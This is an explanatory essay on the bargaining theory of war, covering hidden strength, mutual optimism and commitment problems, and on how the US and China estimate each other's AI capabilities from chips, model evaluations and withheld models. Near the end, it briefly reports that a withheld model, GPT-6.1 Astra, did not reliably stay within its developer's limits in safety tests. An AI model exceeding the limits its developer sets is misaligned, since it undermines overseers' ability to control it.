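# Private information about AI capabilities and the causes of war between states

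## Why would states fight a war that both could avoid?

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, perhaps a province or control of a sea route, and either could try to take it by force. Both know they would lose lives and money by fighting. The theory tries to explain why they don't settle on terms that would spare them those losses. Scholars developed it with armies and territory in mind, and some now apply it to the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war over very capable AI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

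Much of the theory's vocabulary goes back to the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the observation that wars keep recurring despite the lives and money lost in them. Possible explanations are that leaders are irrational, or that they enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought both were important but set them aside to ask whether two governments that weigh these losses carefully, on behalf of the whole state, could still end up fighting. However a war turns out, the two sides could have agreed on the same result beforehand and avoided those losses.

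### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A peaceful division gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers peace whenever its share x is larger than p − cA. B prefers peace whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, when x is smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any share between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so it exists as long as that cost is above zero.

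If state A has a probability p = 0.6 of winning a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Together they get 0.8, because fighting destroys the other 0.2.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Peace, A's share 0.5 (A's limit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Peace, A's share 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Peace, A's share 0.7 (B's limit) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

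State A accepts any share above 0.5 and state B accepts any share above 0.3, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war.

A change in p shifts the range of possible deals but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, A will insist on at least 0.8. War is then worth nothing to B, so B should accept any share it can get. B's terms are much worse, but a deal still exists, so a lead in AI, however large, does not by itself explain a war.

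The costs of war are measured relative to the value of the prize. If the prize doubles in value but the war would do the same damage, each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. Governments that believe their survival is at stake therefore have less room for error in bargaining than governments disputing a border post.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, leaders must not enjoy gambling with their state. Fearon could name only Hitler as a possible exception, and a dislike of risk widens the range. Third, the states must be able to divide the prize. This last assumption looks the most doubtful, since some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. But states can pay each other or link one dispute to another, and in principle they can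 take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did over construction contracts. Fearon granted that an indivisible prize could logically cause a war. He thought that when leaders cannot divide a prize in practice, the cause is usually domestic politics and other obstacles rather than the prize itself.

### What stops states from finding a deal, or keeping it

In the example, war has a positive expected value for both A and B, yet they should still settle, so the familiar explanation that both sides expected to gain from war is not enough. Suppose that A holds only 0.3 of the prize today. It has good reason to threaten war, which would bring it 0.5 on average. But B can expect no more than 0.3 from fighting, so B does better to let A's share rise to, say, 0.55 and keep 0.45. A's dissatisfaction explains why the division changes, but not why the states would fight. The older argument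 that wars happen because no world government prevents them has the same gap. States are free to use force without such a government, but that doesn't explain why they would choose it when a settlement would leave both better off. An explanation has to identify something that stops them from finding a deal that both prefer to war, or from keeping it once they have found it.

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey offered one explanation in *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). He described war as "a dispute about measurements" of power (quoted in Kirkus Reviews), which ends when the combatants roughly agree on the measurement. Blainey also held that a clear imbalance of power is more likely to keep the peace than an even balance, presumably because it leaves less to disagree about.

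The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Let A put its own chance of winning at 0.6, as before, and let B put its own chance at 0.7 instead of 0.4. A still wants more than 0.5, but B now wants more than 0.6, and no division of a prize worth 1 satisfies both. Political scientists call it mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. Slight mutual optimism only shrinks the range of divisions both would accept. The range disappears when the sum of the estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs, which in this example means a sum above 1.2.

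Blainey blamed such disagreements largely on national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon asked how they could arise between governments that reason well. Two rational observers with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they differ, each must know something the other does not. This private information may concern a state's strength or its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of a fight. But private information alone does not explain war, because the two governments could avoid a ruinous war by telling each other what they know.

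States often cannot believably tell each other how strong they are, and this is the first of Fearon's two main mechanisms. A state that seems stronger than it is can expect better terms, so weak and strong states would make the same boast, and a rival learns nothing from it. A state may also hide real strength, because an enemy who knows of it can prepare. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, since Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.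 The two sides' estimates therefore continued to differ, and Russia refused the concessions that might have kept the peace. A state that faces a rival of unknown strength may find it rational to make a demand that carries some risk of war.

The second mechanism, the commitment problem, can cause war even when neither side has private information. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. The typical case is a shift in power. A rising state would gladly promise moderation in exchange for not being attacked while it is weak, but once it is strong it can demand more, and no authority exists to hold it to its word. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack at all. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and expected a bolder Russian policy in the Balkans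 to follow, at Austria's expense. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

The commitment problem also shows where Blainey went too far. In the simplest case of a power shift, two states agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and they fight partly because they agree. States that agree about strength can also fight because one misjudges the other's resolve.

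Fearon added a caution about his first mechanism. If hidden military strength often mattered, a rival's firmness in a crisis should sometimes have convinced leaders that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders very commonly revised their view of a rival's resolve. He suspected that many disagreements about strength arise because wars are hard to forecast, and even competent analysts with the same facts can differ. If he was right, giving a rival the facts will only partly resolve such disagreements.

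### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Newspapers often use the two terms interchangeably, but Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates them by motive. A state that pre-empts does not want war but thinks it has arrived and wants the advantage of striking first, while a state with a preventive motive wants to fight soon, reasoning "better now than later". A preventive attack may be a full war, a limited strike such as Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, or an act of sabotage.

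Both kinds can involve a commitment problem. In the pre-emptive case, the problem can arise without any shift in power over time if the side that attacks first has an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every division on their own. He thought it more likely that they narrow the range of acceptable divisions, which makes other bargaining problems harder to resolve.

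### What advanced AI could change

Advanced AI loosely means the most capable AI systems of the day and the more capable ones that their developers are trying to build. One such goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, contains several definitions. Most describe a system that performs valuable tasks at least as well as a human, across many fields and with some autonomy. The contributors also disagreed widely about timing. Miles Brundage expected systems that beat people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027, Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps thought it was fifteen to thirty years away.

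People fear that AGI could lead to war because it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, lastingly and at tolerable cost. Mueller lists what enthusiasts have imagined: attacks that no one can defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. In terms of the bargaining range, p would approach 1 and the leader's cost of fighting would approach 0, so a rival could hope for almost nothing from any settlement.

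In an essay written thirty years after his article, for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would do this to a nuclear-armed state. Such a state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, and he thinks it unlikely that AGI could reliably disarm it or supply a near-perfect defence. The attacker would then still face enormous losses, however good its chances on the battlefield became. Mueller in effect replies that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

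Even without such extremes, AI may change p faster and less visibly than most sources of military power do. Brundage observes that decisions by private developers already alter the competitive balance within weeks or months. Kreps points out that there are no missiles to count, because much of the progress is in data, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Levy argues that a rapid shift in power is dangerous partly because it leaves the declining state little time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement.

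Fearon gives a reason to think that the balance of military power shifts more slowly than the technology. Factories still have to build a brilliantly designed drone swarm, and then an army has to learn to use it. AI-enabled strength, the military and coercive power that a state actually draws from its AI, can therefore lag well behind its models' test scores. The lag gives a rival time to respond. It also gives the two governments one more thing to estimate differently, since neither can infer the other's strength from a published score.

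All this affects what a state should let its rivals learn about its relative AI standing, meaning how far its usable capability is ahead of or behind theirs and how fast the gap is changing. Disclosure through publication, demonstration, inspection or private briefing could make war less likely by correcting a rival's mistaken estimate and helping the two states reach a peaceful bargain. It could also make war more likely by confirming to the rival that its position is about to get much worse and that it can't rely on any promise from the leader.

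## How does hidden strength turn bargaining into war?

Suppose that state A can make one offer to state B, which must either accept it or fight. The prize is again worth 1, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A would win a war with probability 0.4 if B is strong and 0.7 if B is weak. B knows its own strength, but A can only guess. Game theorists call such a hidden characteristic the state's type. In practice, a state with untested technology might not know its own type.

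A strong B would win with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.5 to it and it will accept nothing less. A weak B would win with probability 0.3 and will accept 0.2. Whichever type B is, some divisions leave both sides better off than war, but A doesn't know which ones.

### A better deal or a lower risk of war

If A offers 0.5, both types of B accept and A keeps 0.5 for certain. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights, and war against a strong B is worth only 0.3 to A. A has no reason to offer an amount between 0.2 and 0.5, because a strong B would still refuse it and a weak B would get more than it needs to accept.

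The table shows what A can expect if it thinks that B is strong with probability 0.3.

| What A offers | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong | A's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (war) | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 or 0.5, if A knew B's type | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

As long as A doesn't know B's type, its best choice is to offer 0.2 and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. A has calculated correctly and doesn't want to fight, but it can only remove the risk by offering 0.5. That is 0.3 more than a weak B needs, and B is probably weak.

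Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Under their general rule, A gambles when it thinks the probability that B is strong is below a threshold. The threshold is the difference between A's chances of winning against the two types, divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of war. Here it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

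A is more careful when both sides would lose more by fighting. If each side stood to lose 0.3, the threshold would fall to one third. A larger hidden difference in strength has the opposite effect. If a strong B could hold A's chance of winning down to 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 0.71. A would then have to give up 0.7 of the prize to satisfy a strong B, and it would be reluctant to concede that much to a state that might be weak. For a given level of suspicion, a rival can therefore be more willing to risk war when the suspected secret weapon would be more powerful.

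The last row of the table shows how much A loses by not knowing B's type. If A knew, it would expect 0.71 instead of 0.65, because in 30 per cent of cases it would avoid a war that destroys 0.2. In this example A gets the whole gain, since a strong B ends up with 0.5 whether it fights or settles. If B could make offers too, it could claim some of the gain.

### Why B cannot simply tell A

If A believed whatever B said, a weak B would claim to be strong and receive 0.5 instead of 0.2, so A learns nothing from what B says. Fearon proved this for a closely related case, in which A is unsure how much damage fighting would do to B. As long as B loses nothing by talking and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and talking does not change the risk of war.

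Fearon's example from July 1914 concerns resolve, but the logic is the same. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" (quoted in Fearon), and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing. A state might do better with a signal that a weaker state would be unable or unwilling to copy, but many signals of this kind, such as mobilising troops, themselves create a risk of war.

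A weak state can also benefit from staying silent. If A thought B was strong with probability 0.7, A would make the safe offer of 0.5. A weak B would then receive 0.3 more than if A knew it was weak, so it would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

Strong states have a different reason for secrecy. Suppose that B is strong only because it has found a flaw in A's defences, and that A could repair the flaw if it learned of it. Disclosing the flaw would reduce B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 and the value of war to B from 0.5 to 0.3, and A would have no reason to offer more than 0.3. Even if B could dictate the terms, it could get no more than 0.5, because A would now expect 0.5 from fighting. B already expected 0.5 from war before the disclosure, so it would gain nothing even if it convinced A completely.

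Japan was in a similar position before its attack on Russia in 1904. Fearon thought this motive for secrecy could explain some disagreements about strength, although he acknowledged that no one had yet worked out the theory. The motive is likely to be strong for cyber weapons, which often depend on flaws the victim would fix if it knew about them.

Governments also hide information for political reasons. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to support British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

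### Can two rational states both be too confident?

The mutual optimism that Blainey described seems possible even between rational governments, since each may have good news about its own forces that the other has not heard. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay argued that this optimism cannot lead to war when governments think carefully enough.

A bet illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think it worth playing with a 4, 5 or 6, since each beats more of Bob's possible numbers than it loses to. But Bob reasons the same way and will not play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. Bob should do the same, which means that a 5 can at best tie too. Once both also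 decline with a 5, a 6 can only tie with another 6, and because of the fee neither of them plays at all.

Fey and Ramsay then prove that rational states never fight if three conditions hold. First, the two governments begin with the same beliefs and differ only in the private information they later receive. Second, if a war occurs, both know it. Third, either can avoid war by choosing a negotiated settlement, on terms that don't depend on who backed down. Under these conditions, each state would realise that the other's willingness to fight was bad news about its own chances. The result still holds if states make some errors of reasoning, such as ignoring unwelcome information in certain situations. It can fail if the two governments start with different beliefs that no private information explains.

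Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011 that Fey and Ramsay's result depends entirely on the third assumption. Alice loses nothing by refusing a bet, but a state can't refuse a war that its rival is determined to start. Suppose negotiations would give B 0.45 of the prize in the running example. A strong B would rather fight, since war is worth 0.5 to it. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules, A can still hold B to 0.45 by choosing to negotiate. There would be no war even if A knew exactly how strong B was, so we can learn little about optimism from the absence of war in their model.

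The two pairs also disagree about what happens just before the fighting starts. If B refuses an offer of 0.2, A learns that B is strong and would now be willing to offer 0.5. Fey and Ramsay object that war happens in the one-offer model only because the rules forbid A to make a second offer. But if refusing 0.2 reliably brought an offer of 0.5, a weak B would refuse too, and A could no longer infer from a refusal that B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar go further and model a case in which A can always prevent war by reopening talks. A then concedes nothing, because B cannot carry out its threat to fight. They also show that if B has three possible types, A can remain fairly confident after a refusal and prefer to risk a second low offer.

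On one definition of optimism, war in the one-offer model happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. B is optimistic when it is strong, and A is optimistic when it thinks B is probably weak enough for a low offer to be worth the risk. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, call this definition misleading because A's optimism is about whether B will accept the offer, and has little to do with whether A expects to do well in a war. They also argue that when only B has private information, as it does here, only one side can be optimistic. They would call bargaining states mutually optimistic only when the two sides' estimates leave no division that both prefer to war.

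The difference matters in the running example. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.55, and a strong B puts its chance at 0.6. The sum is 1.15, below the 1.2 at which no division would be acceptable to both. On their own estimates, A would settle for any share above 0.45 and a strong B for any share above 0.5, so both would prefer a split of 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B to war. But A offers B only 0.2, which a weak B would accept and a strong B would reject. That gamble is worth 0.55 to A on average, while a split that satisfied a strong B would leave A with 0.5 at most. If B is strong, the two states fight, even though they were not confident enough to rule out a deal.

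Slantchev and Tarar are right that private information can lead rational states to war, which Fey and Ramsay do not deny. But Fey and Ramsay are right that war doesn't require mutual optimism in the strict sense. They compare war to the light in an office shared by two students. Both students may be there when the light is on, but either could have switched it on alone. They find that, in a wide class of models where either state can start a war and the peaceful alternative is fixed, war is possible whenever at least one type of one state would expect to gain from it.

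Real governments also may not reason like Alice and Bob. The 2007 result depends on each side treating its rival's firmness as evidence of military strength, and Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders did so in a crisis. If leaders seldom do this, the older idea that wars begin because both sides expect to do well remains plausible, but it would explain war as a result of governments' mistakes.

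### Why hidden strength is worse than hidden costs

Many models of war assume that states know each other's strength but not how much the other would suffer from fighting. Either kind of ignorance may lead a state to offer too little, but Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that the two differ in an important way. They wanted results that did not depend on who makes the first offer or how many rounds of talks there are, so they looked for conditions that any negotiating procedure must satisfy if no state can gain by misrepresenting what it privately knows and either side can always walk away and fight.

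They found that when states are uncertain only about costs, some bargaining procedures never lead to war. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, and A is unsure only about B's costs. War is worth 0.4 to B, minus those costs, so B would accept a 0.4 share of the prize whatever its costs were. A would rather have the remaining 0.6 than fight. A procedure that divided the prize according to the known odds would therefore keep the peace without A having to learn B's costs.

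Fey and Ramsay found that when states are uncertain about strength and the losses from war are small, every bargaining procedure carries some risk of war. In the running example, if A thinks B is strong with probability 0.3, it puts its own average chance of winning at 0.61, so war is worth 0.51 to it. A procedure that never led to war would have to give both types of B the same share, because otherwise the type getting less would imitate the other. That share would have to be at least 0.5 to satisfy a strong B. A would then get at most 0.5, which is less than war is worth to it, so it would rather fight.

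The result depends on the costs of war and on A's beliefs about B's strength. If fighting cost each side 0.15, A would insist on only 0.46 and a strong B on 0.45, so A and both types of B would accept an equal split. At the original costs, if A thought B equally likely to be strong or weak, war would be worth only 0.45 to A. A would still risk war if it could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but if the bargaining procedure allowed only an equal split or war, both sides would choose the split. Better diplomacy can therefore prevent some of the wars that hidden strength would otherwise cause. Preventing the others requires A to learn more about B or war to become more costly.

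*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* explains that B's hidden costs affect only what war is worth to B, while its hidden strength also affects what war is worth to A. A therefore has to consider which types of B would fight and what it can infer from B not having attacked.

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which two states may have an unproven military technology. Each state is equally likely to have a working offensive version, only a defence against it, or neither. A state with the offensive version wins 90 per cent of wars against a rival with neither, but only 30 per cent against a rival with the defence. In all other wars, each side has an even chance of winning. The peaceful settlement gives each state half of the prize. Either state can start a war, which costs each of them less than one fifteenth of the prize.

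Two states that have only the defence stay at peace, even though war looks slightly better to each than the settlement. Each can expect to win about 57 per cent of its wars, averaged over the three possible rivals. But a rival with the offensive version would attack anyway, so the defender's own decision matters only if the rival lacks it. Against a rival without it, the defender has only an even chance of winning, and war would bring losses with no expected gain. A state with the offensive version always attacks, even when its rival has neither capability and is pessimistic about its own chances.

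Fey and Ramsay had poison gas, tanks and early military drones in mind, but an untested AI-enabled weapon would fit the example equally well.

They also describe a case in which war can occur even though every type of state expects it to be worse than the settlement. Some states have a weakness that the others could exploit. If each government expects any rival without the weakness to attack, it will conclude that a rival that has not attacked is vulnerable, and it may attack for that reason. The same states could remain at peace if each expected the other to hold back, because restraint would then not be a sign of weakness.

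### What fighting reveals

In the one-offer example, B's refusal shows that it is strong. If A can make further offers, a weak B also has a reason to refuse the first one, so A needs better evidence of B's strength. Battles can provide it, because a weak state can't win as often as a strong one.

Suppose A initially thinks B is strong with probability 0.3. A strong B wins any single battle with probability 0.6, and a weak B with probability 0.3. A should raise its estimate to about 0.46 after one victory for B, and to about 0.63 after two in a row, because a strong B wins two in a row with probability 0.36 and a weak B with probability 0.09. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so if the rest of the bargain has not changed, A would now rather offer 0.5 than continue to gamble. On this view, wars start because states disagree about what they could achieve by fighting, and end when the fighting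 has brought their estimates close enough together.

Fearon concludes that a state may choose war to prove its strength because its word is unreliable. A rising state may want to show that it is stronger than others realise, and a state that seems to be declining may want to show that it is not in decline.

If war persists because the two sides are still learning about each other, it should end soon after they have learned enough. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that many wars continue long after that point. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's own later judgement that after a few years of such a war, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Private information can therefore hardly explain why these wars continued, though it might explain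 how they began.

The objection is weaker for wars between states, which are usually shorter. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 that Powell cites lasted about fifteen months on average, and only thirteen lasted three years or more. But these long wars were among the most destructive, so a theory that explains them badly leaves much of the harm of war poorly explained.

Powell's other objection is that informational models misdescribe what states do once they know the truth. In the running example, A always settles when it knows B's type, however much it has to concede, because a settlement saves the 0.2 that war would destroy. Most informational models share this feature, and Powell thinks it leads to an odd reading of the 1930s, in which Britain and France went to war because they were still unsure how much Hitler wanted and offered him too little. They were unsure at first, and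 they made a series of growing concessions to find out what would satisfy him, which fits the theory. But Britain became more certain after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and what it had learned made it less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him" (quoted in Powell).

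Powell accepts that uncertainty was important throughout the decade. One could also argue that war broke out because Hitler doubted that Britain would fight for Poland, but Powell finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 this way. In his view, some states would fight each other even if neither had private information, and for them better information brings war closer. He looks for the cause of such wars in commitment problems, above all in large, rapid shifts of power.

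## What can a state see of a rival's AI, and what stays hidden?

In the running example, state A knew nothing about B's strength beyond a rough probability. A government watching a rival's AI programme knows more. It can count data centres and test the models the rival's firms release, but it has to guess how good the unreleased models are and how the rival's armed forces use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect observers to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, which could produce mutual optimism.

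### Chips, data centres and electricity

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run capable models, and a rival can observe this hardware more easily than the rest of an AI programme. Large data centres need heavy power and cooling equipment, which analysts can find in satellite images. Trade data and manufacturers' accounts give a rough idea of how many chips each country buys. Analysts can check these estimates against the power that data centres use. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site that uses 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them.

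By one measure, the United States has a large lead over China in AI hardware. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and cluster performance measures how effectively they work together.

A rival could misread such figures in several ways. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese firms rent chips abroad, so a count of data centres in China misses some of the chips they use. Smuggled chips don't appear in trade data, and a building may be half empty or contain older chips than its power supply suggests. Even an exact count would not show how well developers use the chips. If Chinese firms needed only half as much computing power as American firms for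 the same result, a five-to-one American advantage in hardware would amount to two and a half to one. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do work for the army.

### Released models

Once a firm releases a model, anyone can test it. Outsiders learn most from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, so that others can run the models on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for another Chinese model.

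The United States can examine China's open models more closely than China can examine the leading American ones, which are mostly closed. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. A Chinese evaluator with access only to the public versions might underrate those models, especially at cyber attacks.

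Developers can also choose tests that their models do well on. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, some of them private, and found V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, they scored 44 and 78.

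To combine the tests, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then looks for the date when American models first reached the Chinese model's ability. On its published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

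Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends. A developer that wanted to hide a model's strength could withhold such advice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

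A good score also does not show how the developer achieved it. The developer may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to the practice. Both claims come from one of the rivals, but whether they are true matters to any forecast. If Chinese firms depend on American models, the gap could widen when American firms cut off their access.

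### How far apart are the United States and China?

Using an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. Chinese firms make many of the strongest open-weight models and American firms make the leading closed ones, but this lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries because it leaves out Chinese closed models.

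Estimates for cyber tasks are not much more consistent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the gap at four to seven months. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, longer than its average for general ability. CAISI found a shorter gap on cyber tasks than overall for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. The model matched an American one from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

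Some commentators give much smaller figures. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief said that the gap had shrunk to two or three months, but gave no source or method. When the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that July, Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had all but erased the American lead. A Flanders-China newsletter article, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

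| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, according to CAISI | April 2026 | The same, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
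| Epoch AI | October 2026 | The same, on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Not given here | Models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| The Cipher Brief | 2026 | No method given | 2–3 months |
| Flanders-China | After July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | A couple of weeks |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Axios pointed to Kimi K3's success in front-end coding, or building the visible parts of websites and apps. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder suggested in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that distillation may explain the difference.

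Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* found that they do so by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who rent an open model from another company may receive a degraded version. CAISI reduced this risk by running the Chinese models itself and reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

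The gap between Chinese and American models is smallest just after a strong Chinese release and grows when the next American model appears. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. In late November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

One AI model can be "behind" another in more than one sense. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 reached its score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after the first closed model to do so. But the best closed model had already scored 60, and Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, might need more or less than 3.4 months to reach that score.

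Washington could believe it leads by eight months while Beijing puts the gap at two, and both could cite test results. This supports Fearon's suspicion that competent analysts with the same facts can disagree about how strong each side is. Publishing more scores would help only if the two governments also agreed on which tests matter.

### Models that firms withhold

Most of these estimates compare publicly available models, so they show little about what either country has in its laboratories. Suppose the best released American model is four months ahead of the best released Chinese one. If American firms use each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and Chinese firms release theirs at once, the real gap is seven months. If the Chinese firms wait three months and the Americans don't wait at all, the real gap is only one month. A rival usually doesn't know how long either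 country's firms wait.

A country's released models can understate its best AI. The American developer Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21, GPT-5.5 a score of 41 and Mythos Preview a score of 57. Anyone who compared GLM-5.2 only with GPT-5.5, which was released, would have seen a gap of 20 points instead of 36. GPT-5.5 did beat Mythos Preview on another cyber test. Because CAISI published these scores, China could learn roughly how strong Mythos Preview was, but it could not check them.

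Outsiders know less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned public release after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set. A rival government could learn from this report that the model existed and had a serious fault, but it would have to guess how capable the model was and whether OpenAI was using it internally.

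A firm could also exaggerate what it has not released, perhaps to attract investors, and a government could do the same to impress a rival. Either claim would be hard to disprove, and secrecy can protect a weak programme as well as a strong one. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealment and deception among the ways to defend an AI programme against attack, so a state that fears a preventive attack has another reason to hide its work.

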